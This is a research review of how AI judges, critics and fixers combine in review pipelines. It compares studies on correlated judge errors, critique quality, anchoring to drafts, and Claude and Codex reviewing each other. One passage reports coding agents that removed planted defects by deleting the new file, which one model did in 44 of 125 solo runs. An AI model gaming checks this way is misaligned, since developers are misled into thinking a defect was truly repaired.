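A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It compared them with ordinary language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which can reason before giving a verdict. Both kinds judged essays, chat replies and other work that people had already rated.

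The researchers compared Jev's most confident errors on rating scales with the three language models' ratings of the same items. In 96.0% of cases, they had given the same wrong rating. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cascade, in which the decision model judges every case and passes only those it is uncertain about to a language model. This often cut costs by more than half. But with the cheaper language models as the second stage, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off for uncertainty chosen on the test data. With Jev as the first stage, there were few cases where Jev was confidently right and the language model was wrong.

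Some of these shared errors may be differences of opinion. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. A different design doesn't guarantee different training, either. The Decider is a version of a Qwen model, and its developers' training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as the OpenAI judge in the test, to label some examples.

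### Quality against variety

Models' mistakes tend to become less independent as the models improve, so developers may have to choose between more capable models and more independent ones. The clearest evidence on this trade-off comes from systems that combine several answers. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), several models answer a question, and an aggregator model reads the answers and writes a new one. The aggregator acts as the fixer, and there is no separate critic. Using several different models gave better results than taking several answers from one model.

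*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that combining several answers from the best available model can work better than combining answers from different models. The six models it used scored between 25.4 and 53.1 individually on a test of following instructions. Combining answers from all six raised the score to 59.1, while combining six answers from the best model raised it to 65.7. Answers from the same model also differ from each other, so this approach keeps some variety without bringing in answers from weaker models.

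Li and colleagues compared the effects of quality and variety by fitting a regression to about 70 combinations of models and sampling settings on each of three benchmarks. An increase of one standard deviation in the contributors' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points in the final result, and the same increase in variety with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Variety therefore helped when quality stayed the same. When 30 answers from one model had already been combined, adding a second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2%, but adding one that was 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%.

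Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, reply that the result depends on how the system combines the answers. An aggregator that blends them loses the benefit of one outstanding answer, while a judge that picks one can keep it. Their model gives the quality of the judge's choice as

**Quality = s × (average quality of the best answer) + (1 − s) × (average quality of all answers)**

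Here s is the judge's skill, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for always choosing the best answer. Suppose the strongest model averages 70 points, while a mixed team's answers average 60 and its best answer to each question averages 80. The mixed team beats the strongest model only if s is above (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5.

In an experiment on 42 tasks, a mixed team of models with a judge picking the answer had a win rate of 0.81 against a single model. A team of identical models had a win rate of 0.51, and a mixed team whose answers were blended had 0.18. When independent judges scored the outputs, the direction of the results held but the win rates shrank by 53% to 67%, so the original scoring had exaggerated the advantage. The theoretical model behind the experiment also assumes that a judge gains nothing by choosing among several answers from the same AI model. That conflicts with the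 results of Saunders and colleagues, who saw a gain from sampling eight answers and keeping the best.

Other results suggest that the task matters too. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that with eight agents, a mixture of models beat the best single model by up to 14.28 points on formal logic questions. According to *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026), too many different solutions can make the correct one harder to pick out, especially in reasoning tasks.

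For a review pipeline, these findings are a stronger argument against a weak fixer than against a weak critic. A weak fixer's text goes straight into the result, as a weak contributor's does in a blended answer, whereas a weak critic only makes suggestions, which the author or a test can reject and keep the original draft. The small open-weight judges in Hossain and colleagues' study might be worth consulting where a program can easily check each objection, but probably not where the fixer has to accept objections unchecked.

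## Is finding the flaw or fixing it the harder half?

A developer deciding whether to pay for a better critic or a better fixer needs to know which one limits the pipeline. In the formula for net gain, the pipeline repairs a share d·f of flawed drafts, where d is the share the critic flags and f is the share of those that the fixer repairs. If d = 0.3 and f = 0.8, the pipeline repairs 24% of flawed drafts. A perfect critic would raise that to 80%, but a perfect fixer would raise it only to 30%. If d = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a perfect critic would raise the share repaired only from 18% to 20%.

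Researchers measure finding or fixing on its own by supplying the other half. For example, if they tell a fixer exactly where the flaw is, its failures can't be due to a critic's mistake about the location.

### Correcting a mistake in a known place

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle. For four kinds, at least three people read each solution and marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, a bracket-matching task, a program labelled most of the solutions.

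Five models then had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7% on its own solutions.

To test correction alone, Tyen and colleagues used labelled mistake locations instead of a critic, and used PaLM 2 as both author and fixer. PaLM 2 kept the steps before the mistake, wrote a different version of the faulty step and continued from there. It received no explanation of the error. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen location.

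| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers broken, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Bracket matching | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Models corrected wrong answers 1.7 to 3.5 times as often when given the mistake's true location as when given a random one. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model had the true location, so fixing them was hard too, at least with one attempt and no explanation of the mistake.

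The procedure could also make right answers wrong, because some solutions reached the right answer despite a faulty step. On the object-tracking task, these rates would raise an author's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. When the researchers simulated less reliable critics, the procedure corrected more answers than it made wrong on most tasks once the critic identified the faulty step about 60–70% of the time. None of the five models reached that level overall.

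Guessing the wrong location for an error can make a model less likely to correct it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, three models guessed where their own errors were and then tried to correct them. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without a guessed location but only 15.5% with one, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek improved, correcting eight of 30 errors instead of five. Recognising that an answer was wrong also had little to do with correcting it. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and Claude only 10.1%, yet they corrected similar shares.

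### Better feedback for the same fixer

A critic usually explains a flaw as well as locating it. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) measured how much the explanation matters. A model wrote a program, and unit tests determined whether it worked. If it failed, a critic explained why, and the model that wrote the program used the explanation and the error message to repair it. The critic only had to diagnose failures that the tests had already detected.

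When one model filled every role, repair was often no better than writing the same total number of new programs from scratch. Comparing the two at an equal number of tokens showed the same trends. With GPT-4 on a set of programming puzzles, ten drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many puzzles as the same total number of new programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many.

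Repair became more worthwhile when a stronger model explained the errors. At every budget tested, GPT-3.5 did better repairing its programs with GPT-4's explanations than it did repairing them with its own or writing fresh programs. Code Llama improved in the same way with explanations from GPT-3.5. These results show that the weaker model's own explanations limited its repairs. They don't show that the stronger model is better used to explain errors than to write the programs itself, because the comparisons were only with the weaker model working alone.

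The researchers also replaced GPT-4's explanations with those of human programmers. Sixteen people wrote 80 explanations for 40 of GPT-4's failing programs, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs for each. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. On the hardest puzzles, it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. People rarely supplied code for GPT-4 to copy, but their explanations were more accurate. On a quick reading, 7 of the 80 human explanations were clearly wrong, compared with 32 of 80 from GPT-4.

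Olausson and colleagues therefore agree with Tyen and colleagues that poor diagnosis limited self-repair. Their figures also show a second limit, since about 85% of repairs on the hardest puzzles failed even with human help.

### What newer models have changed

Current models need little help with flaws they can see in the code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and gave the changes to coding agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1. In one condition, the agent had to find and fix the defects alone. In the other, a commercial checker reported where each defect was and what the repair should achieve, but did not supply a patch. Each model tried every change five times in each condition.

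Agents working alone repaired defects that were visible in the code, such as calls that still used a function's old name, in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. Other defects broke architecture rules that were not visible in the code, such as which part of a program may import another. Agents alone repaired these in 5 to 19 of 45 runs, depending on the model, and in 35 to 45 when given the checker's findings. The models seem to have lacked information rather than skill. A critic from another model family that reads the same code would probably lack that information too.

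When Wynter counted a repair only if the code also compiled and kept its new feature, the checker's findings raised the repair rate from 26% to 69% for Haiku, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet and from 45% to 93% for Fable. Wynter's company makes the checker. Agents with its findings could also make a second repair attempt and got a warning if they had deleted a new file. The warning matters because deleting the file is an easy way to remove a defect, and Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs when working alone.

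For very hard bugs, fixing the flaw is still harder than finding it. *SoK* (2026) tested 13 ways of generating patches for 80 operating-system crashes, all chosen because the developers' first fix had needed revision. Without help, the patches edited at least one correct file 55–66% of the time. Supplying the correct files or functions raised this to 95–100%, but no method repaired more than five of the 80 crashes.

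Other tests also show small gains from giving a model only the location of an error. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9% of its errors. Marking the most suspect words raised this to 19.9%, close to the result with the true error locations. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) cites a study by Al Awad and Ivanov in which a coding system resolved 44.7% of software issues without being given file locations, about 49% with predicted locations and 52.4% with the true ones.

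Targeted repair did worse in Jha's own experiment. Models with 24 to 32 billion parameters had written programs that failed their tests, and a standard technique used the failing tests to identify the most suspicious lines. The model then either rewrote only those lines or wrote a new program without seeing the old one. In the main comparison, 4.4% of targeted attempts succeeded, compared with 10.1% of fresh ones. In almost half of the targeted attempts, the model wrote the same lines again. A fixer that can edit the whole program and read an explanation might do better.

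Detecting the flaws was a separate obstacle in that experiment. Of 488 faulty programs, 212 passed every test a developer would normally have, so a repair loop that starts only when a test fails would never have tried to fix them.

### When the feedback is nearly perfect

A critic that knows the right answer should give close to the best possible diagnosis. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such a critic to test how much of the remaining failure is due to the fixer. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and for some tasks the full solution, and explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. The fixer, which had written the original answer, then tried again up to ten times. The fixers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning.

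Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared this accuracy with a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of all the feedback. Even the best models finished 15–25% below the ceiling on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These figures overstate how well the models fix their answers, because the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right, a practice Huang and colleagues had criticised in earlier studies.

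The quality of the feedback still mattered. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why the two Claude models still failed some questions on four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the Claude models not using clear and accurate feedback, and at most 31% to poor feedback. Human labellers agreed with 96% of the classifications in a sample. The researchers call the failure to use good feedback "feedback resistance", but the term covers both models that ignore advice and models that can't carry it out. For instance, no model passed 20% after ten rounds on a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, which looks more like inability.

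Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Overconfidence.** The probability a model gave to its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct it.
- **Familiarity.** Models were no more resistant on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.
- **Complexity.** Problems that need more reasoning steps produced hardly any more resistance.
- **Unusually hard questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, with little overlap.
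- **Repetition.** Making the output more random helped little. Discarding answers that the model had already tried helped more, but did not close the gap.

The lack of overlap is the most useful result for someone choosing a fixer. If one model can't use a correct diagnosis, another may be able to, so a third model could be worth adding as the fixer even when the critic is already good. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, because each author model repaired its own work.

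### Scoring a critique by the correction

The value of a critique depends on whether it leads to a better answer, but older tests often scored only the critic's verdict. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people check the critiques in one such test and found that in 26% of cases the verdict was right but the critique was poor. In their own benchmark, a model writes both a critique and a corrected answer, and they score only the answer. Since the same model does both, the score can't show whether the critique or the correction went wrong.

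Six models answered questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, then each criticised and corrected its own answers. Each also corrected the same set of other models' drafts, half of which were wrong. The table shows average accuracy over eight sets of questions.

| Model | Answering alone | Correcting its own answers | Correcting the fixed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
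| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Five of the six models made their own answers worse, while all six raised the fixed drafts above their starting accuracy of 50%. This is weaker support for cross-model review than it appears, because the drafts had more errors to correct than most of the models' own answers. Four models also did better when they answered the questions without seeing a draft, so replacing the draft would have worked better for them than correcting it.

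The exception, o1-mini, is a reasoning model, and Tang and colleagues suggest that its design or training makes it better at reflecting on its work. But some of its improvement may come from the scoring. Its first answers scored 68.1% on one set of science questions where every other model scored at least 86.7%, which could mean that the grader failed to read some of its answers.

### Varying the critic and the fixer separately

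An experiment that directly compares finding flaws with fixing them should pair each of several critics with each of several fixers and report the results for every pair. No published study seems to do this. *IDRBench* (2026) paired three research agents with three feedback models and found similar scores whichever model gave the feedback, but 98% of that feedback clarified what the user wanted rather than pointing out flaws.

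Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) came closest to answering this question in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters as author, critic and fixer, and varied the size of one while keeping the other two at 32 billion. For each role, the table shows the gap between the best and worst results across model sizes, in points on each task's own scale.

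| Task | Changing the author | Changing the critic | Changing the fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Speeding up code | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Completing stories | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The fixer's size mattered most on every task, and the critic's size mattered least. In the Gemma 3 family, the critic's size again mattered least, but the author's size often mattered more than the fixer's.

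Across different author and fixer sizes, criticism from the smallest Qwen model still gave results 3.7 to 11.1 points better on average than revision without criticism. When the researchers read a sample of critiques of logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's and 70% of the largest critic's were not misleading. The largest critic mainly differed in finding more errors, and the fixer didn't always make use of them.

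Small fixers often did damage. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and fixer size, the final version was worse than the draft. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the smallest fixer had spoiled a draft. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the fixer changed correct parts of the draft while trying to follow it. This may be partly because each fixer had to write out the whole solution again, which gives a weak model many chances to introduce errors. The fixer's size might matter less in a pipeline where it edits only a few lines.

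These results seem to contradict Olausson and colleagues, who found that a better critic helped a great deal. But in their experiment, tests had already shown that the program was wrong, and the stronger critics differed from the model that wrote it in more than size. In Yang, Harris and colleagues' experiment, the critics came from one model family and may have shared blind spots that extra size didn't remove.

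Two other studies gave the same kinds of feedback to different fixer models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gave a large and a small model flawed answers to improve, with or without outside feedback. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) had Qwen models translate English requirements into formal logic, with either informative or uninformative feedback. The table lists these results alongside Wynter's.

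| Task | Fixer | Success without useful feedback | Success with useful feedback | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving answers | Small model | 26% | 53% | 36% |
| | Large model | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Formal logic | Qwen2.5-3B | 17.5% | 44.0% | 32% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 76.0% | 52% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 88.0% | 98.0% | 83% |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Repairing code | Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 58% |
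| | Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 82% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 87% |

In the first two studies, weaker fixers gained more points from feedback because they started with more failures. In all three, stronger fixers turned a larger share of their failures into successes, so good criticism is more valuable when the fixer is better.

### A strong critic with a weak fixer

A strong critic helps a weak fixer most when it supplies something the fixer could not have worked out. In Wynter's experiment, Sonnet with the checker's findings repaired twice as many runs as the larger Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost. The case for using a strong critic with a weak fixer is weaker when the critic's advantage is general ability. In the other two studies in the table, the small models with useful feedback did worse than the large models without it, so a developer with access to the stronger model might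 do better to have it make the repair.

Some models are too weak to fix a flaw even when given an exact diagnosis. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) gave Claude models a precise record of every case in which their formal description of a program failed. Sonnet repaired its description completely in two of three runs. Haiku's description passed 6 of 28 cases and did not improve over three rounds of feedback.

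A weak fixer also needs a check on its output. Haiku's repair rate with Wynter's checker fell from 86% to 69% once the researchers tested whether the code compiled and kept its feature. If no such test exists, the pipeline should at least be able to keep the original draft.

### A weak critic with a strong fixer

The evidence for the reverse pairing is more promising but less certain. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B criticise Qwen3-8B's answers, which Qwen3-8B then revised. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the critic alone was 40.0% accurate, yet its criticism raised the larger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of only two problems.

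With two Phi-4 models, the same arrangement raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions. The main comparison did not include a revision without criticism, so some of the larger gain could come from a second attempt. To test whether the quality of the criticism mattered, the researchers reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, when such critiques were available. They counted how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On the instruction test, the rate was 77.8% without revision, 88.0% with the bad critiques and 90.8% with the ordinary ones, so most of the gain there did not depend on good criticism. On GPQA, the bad critiques eliminated the gain.

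The evidence is less clear on whether a strong fixer can ignore bad advice. In nine of the 50 spoiled drafts that Yang, Harris and colleagues examined, the critique was misleading, and the largest fixer ignored it while the smallest followed it. But the researchers had chosen cases in which the largest fixer did better, so the nine drafts don't show how often it ignores bad advice. *Opera* (2026) gave a critic's notes to four coding models and found that stronger models solved more additional tasks with the notes than weaker ones did, but also failed more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved, possibly because they act on feedback more readily.

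It is therefore reasonable to pair a cheap critic with a strong fixer if the critic rarely raises false alarms on the fixer's work, or if a test can catch the mistakes those false alarms cause. Training the critic may also help. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a critic trained with one author model can improve the work of stronger ones.

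## When a second model revises a draft, where does the gain come from?

When a second model reviews and rewrites a draft, the result may be better because the model corrected the draft or because it solved the problem again from scratch. A developer needs to know which, because if the second model solves every problem from scratch, the first model is unnecessary.

### Four conditions

Ning and colleagues tested pairs of models under four conditions to find out how much the draft contributes. The reviewer both diagnosed the flaws and fixed them.

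| Condition | Who answers | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Author alone | Author | The question |
| Revision | Reviewer | The question, the author's draft and instructions to review it |
| No draft | Reviewer | The question |
| Empty draft | Reviewer | The question, a placeholder and the same review instructions |

The placeholder looks like an answer but contains no information about the task. For a multiple-choice question, it is two stock sentences and an arbitrary letter. For a programming problem, it is a function that does nothing.

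The gain from revision then splits into three parts:

**Revision − author alone = (no draft − author alone) + (empty draft − no draft) + (revision − empty draft)**

The first bracket is the *re-solving effect*, or how much better the reviewer is than the author when each answers the question on its own. The second is the *scaffold effect*, the benefit of the review instructions and the outline of an answer. The third is the *content effect*, the benefit of what the author wrote.

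### Multiple-choice questions

In one test, GPT-4o mini answered the 198 science questions in GPQA and Gemini 3 Flash revised its answers. Revision raised accuracy from 33.3% to 87.4%. But Gemini scored 89.9% with no draft and 90.4% with an empty one, so the 54-point gain is not evidence that reviewing the draft helped.

| Effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Re-solving | 89.9 − 33.3 | +56.6 |
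| Scaffold | 90.4 − 89.9 | +0.5 |
| Content | 87.4 − 90.4 | −3.0 |

The results for individual questions are consistent with this. Gemini corrected 110 of GPT-4o mini's 132 wrong answers, but it also answered 105 of those 110 questions correctly without seeing a draft. A developer who sent the questions straight to Gemini would have paid for one call instead of two and got slightly better answers.

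The other multiple-choice tests gave similar results. Ning and colleagues also used a second pair of models and 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The table shows the effects in points:

| Questions | Author → reviewer | Total gain | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → GPT-5 mini | +17.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
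| GPQA | GPT-4o mini → Gemini 3 Flash | +54.0 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → GPT-5 mini | +7.5 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE | GPT-4o mini → Gemini 3 Flash | +26.2 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |

None of the content effects is statistically significant, but with so few questions the test could easily miss a benefit of a few points. The strongest evidence that the draft helps comes from GPT-5 mini on GPQA, where it scored 79.3% when revising and 76.3% with no draft. It answered 17 questions correctly only with the draft and 11 only without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Flash-Lite is also closer to its reviewer in ability than GPT-4o mini is, so its drafts may have been more useful.

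Comparing the real drafts with the placeholder may make them look slightly better than they are. The placeholder's arbitrary answer letter is wrong about three times in four, so a reviewer that takes it seriously will do worse than it would with no draft.

### Programming problems

Code gave a different pattern. The test used 1,054 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competitive programming problems.

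| Condition | Flash-Lite → GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini → Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Author alone | 50.6% | 28.5% |
| Reviewer, no draft | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| Reviewer, author's draft | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| Reviewer, empty draft | 87.0% | 86.0% |

Revising the author's draft beat the reviewer's own unaided attempt by 23 points in one pair and 35 in the other. Both reviewers did better still when Ning and colleagues replaced the draft with a function that does nothing. Without this fourth condition, the author's draft would have looked very valuable. The do-nothing function raised scores over the unaided attempt by 25.9 and 42.9 points (the scaffold effects), while using the real draft in its place lowered them by 3.1 and 7.9 points (the content effects, both statistically significant).

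Ning and colleagues suggest that an empty program helps because the reviewer treats the task as completing and repairing a submission, including the parts that read input and print output. Replacing the function's name with a generic one changed accuracy by less than a point, so the name doesn't explain the effect. However, the empty-draft condition adds both the empty program and instructions to review it, and the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

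Code may also be less of an exception than these labels imply. A placeholder contains no solution, so the reviewer had to solve each problem from scratch. Gemini scored 43.1% when simply asked for a program and 86.0% when given a placeholder. It could evidently solve these problems already, and the plain request must have lowered its score. One possible reason is that it returned incomplete or badly formatted programs, the kind of grading problem that *The Calibration Floor* warns about. If the empty-draft score is the better measure of what Gemini can do alone, re-solving accounts for a gain of 57.5 points on code, and GPT-4o mini's drafts reduced that gain by 7.9 points.

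### How a bad draft does harm

Weak drafts hurt results more on harder problems. With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, the content effect was −0.6 points on easy problems, −3.4 on medium ones and −5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the reviewer keeps too much of the draft. In one example, the reviewer kept the draft's fragile way of reading the input, and the program failed.

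In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured anchoring directly, though with the same model as author, critic and fixer. Small coding models got up to eight more attempts at problems they had failed. They saw either the original request alone or the request with their failed program and a notice that it was wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B eventually solved 74.9% of all the problems with fresh attempts and 68.8% when it saw its failed programs.

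When models saw their earlier program, they often wrote nearly the same one again. Across the three Qwen model sizes, 33% to 68% of these retries were near-copies, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Adding solutions to other tasks made no measurable difference, so the extra length of the prompt was not the problem.

The penalty depended on how good the first attempts were. A DeepSeek model that solved 20% of the problems at the first attempt lost 13.8 points by looking at its failures, while a Qwen model that solved 71% lost 1.9, a drop that could be chance. Ning and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since a reviewer that tends to stay close to a draft loses the most when the draft is bad.

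### Reversing the roles

If anchoring to a bad draft makes the revision worse, anchoring to a good one should make it better. Ning and colleagues tested this by having the stronger model in each pair write the draft and the weaker one revise it.

| Task | Author → reviewer | Author alone | Revision | Reviewer, no draft | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5 mini → Flash-Lite | 77.3% | 72.2% | 62.6% | +14.6 |
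| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-4o mini | 89.9% | 57.6% | 34.3% | +26.8 |
| HLE | GPT-5 mini → Flash-Lite | 18.0% | 16.4% | 14.2% | +2.9 |
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-4o mini | 41.7% | 22.0% | 11.1% | +12.0 |
| Code | GPT-5 mini → Flash-Lite | 59.5% | 64.6% | 52.2% | +3.2 |
| Code | Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-4o mini | 43.7% | 51.6% | 28.2% | +25.1 |

The content effect was positive in all six tests and significant in all but the first HLE test, so weak reviewers do use what a strong author gives them. But on all four multiple-choice tests, the draft scored higher than the revision. On GPQA, Gemini's draft helped GPT-4o mini score 57.6% instead of about 34%, but 89.9% of Gemini's answers were right before GPT-4o mini revised them.

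On code, the weak reviewers improved the strong authors' programs by 5.1 and 7.9 points. Gemini wrote its drafts from the same plain request that limited it as a reviewer, so some drafts may have had simple faults that even GPT-4o mini could repair. In both pairs, the best result on code came when the stronger model started from an empty program, without help from the weaker one.

### Claude and Codex review each other

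Ning and colleagues paired models of clearly unequal ability, whereas developers often pair two of the best models available. Xiang and colleagues tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, all newer than either model's training data. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It both found the flaws and fixed them, as in Ning and colleagues' study.

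| Author | Reviewer | Problems solved | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 | 68 s |
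| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 | 112 s |

Codex's drafts gained 18.1 points when Claude reviewed them and 12.9 points when Codex reviewed them itself. Claude's drafts gained nothing from self-review and lost 8.6 points when Codex reviewed them. All three changes remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, though the loss only narrowly (p = 0.046).

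No arrangement with a reviewer beat Claude working alone, except that Codex with self-review was somewhat faster. Compared with Codex alone, Claude's review cost about $1.40 for each additional problem solved, and Codex's self-review cost about $0.95. Switching the author from Codex to Claude would have cost about $0.18 for each additional problem solved.

The direct comparison doesn't establish that having Codex write and Claude review works better than the reverse. The two orders gave different results on 18 problems. Codex followed by Claude solved 13 of these, and Claude followed by Codex solved the other five. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.096, or 0.14 after correction). The significant results come from comparing each author's drafts before and after review.

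### Differences in skill

The simplest explanation is that Claude is better at these problems. The final score depended mostly on which model reviewed last. It was 91.4% when Claude reviewed its own drafts and 89.7% when it reviewed Codex's, compared with 84.5% when Codex reviewed its own drafts and 82.8% when it reviewed Claude's. If Codex had relied heavily on the drafts, it should have done much better with Claude's, since far more of them were right.

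The net-gain formula also predicts that a reviewer can easily do more harm than good when it revises a strong author's work. Only ten of Claude's drafts were wrong and 106 were right, so Codex had few to repair and many it could break. Codex broke 12% of Claude's right drafts, compared with 7% of its own. Even at the 7% rate, it would have broken about eight of Claude's programs while repairing three. That is a net loss of about five problems, roughly half the actual net loss of ten.

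*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link between gains and skill when five models revised one another's answers. Each reviser read another model's answer with a short explanation, then kept or replaced the answer. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, only the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, improved answers from most of the others. How much it helped depended on how much weaker the other model was, and the researchers saw no sign that it was responding to particular errors. When the models guessed a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, they almost always made one another's answers worse.

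Xiang and colleagues' design can't separate skill at solving a problem from skill at reviewing a solution. It would have helped to add a condition in which Claude received an empty program, or one in which Claude listed Codex's errors for Codex to fix. Claude's advantage over Codex as a reviewer could include better diagnosis as well as better programming, since a stronger model's explanations improved a weaker model's fixes in Olausson and colleagues' experiment.

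### Differences in outlook

If different blind spots were the main reason for the gains, each model should repair the other's mistakes more often than its own. Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 wrong drafts, while Codex repaired 21, but greater skill would also produce that difference. Claude's ten wrong drafts are a fairer test, because a weaker model with different blind spots might still catch mistakes that Claude misses. Codex and Claude each repaired three of them. Ten drafts are too few to rule out a benefit from different blind spots, but they provide no evidence of one.

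Most of the improvement in Codex's drafts didn't require a different model. Codex gained 12.9 of the 18.1 points by taking a second look at its own work, so differences between Claude and Codex account for at most 5.2. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude checks its work more thoroughly while writing, since it took more than twice as long to write a draft. If so, Codex might gain some of those 12.9 points by taking longer on its first attempt.

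Some repairs needed neither skill nor a fresh perspective. In one case, the grader couldn't read a Codex draft because of formatting marks around the program, and Claude fixed it by removing them. A short script could do the same. Xiang and colleagues discarded problems on which their software failed to extract a program, but that check did not catch this kind of fault.

The best hint that a reviser's outlook matters comes from people. Tao and colleagues also had crowdworkers revise the models' answers, and the revisions helped at least as often as they hurt for nearly every model and task. This was true even for the film ratings, where the models' first answers were more accurate than the workers' own, so a reviser can improve the work of a more accurate author. But people differ from language models in more ways than Claude differs from GPT, and no pair of models in these experiments clearly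 showed the same benefit.

### The effect of the prompt

Part of the damage may come from the reviewer's instructions. Xiang and colleagues told it to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and to output a program every time, changed or not. It had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. In one of the 13 programs that Codex broke, Claude had correctly used a sorted list to track a median. Codex replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new version failed.

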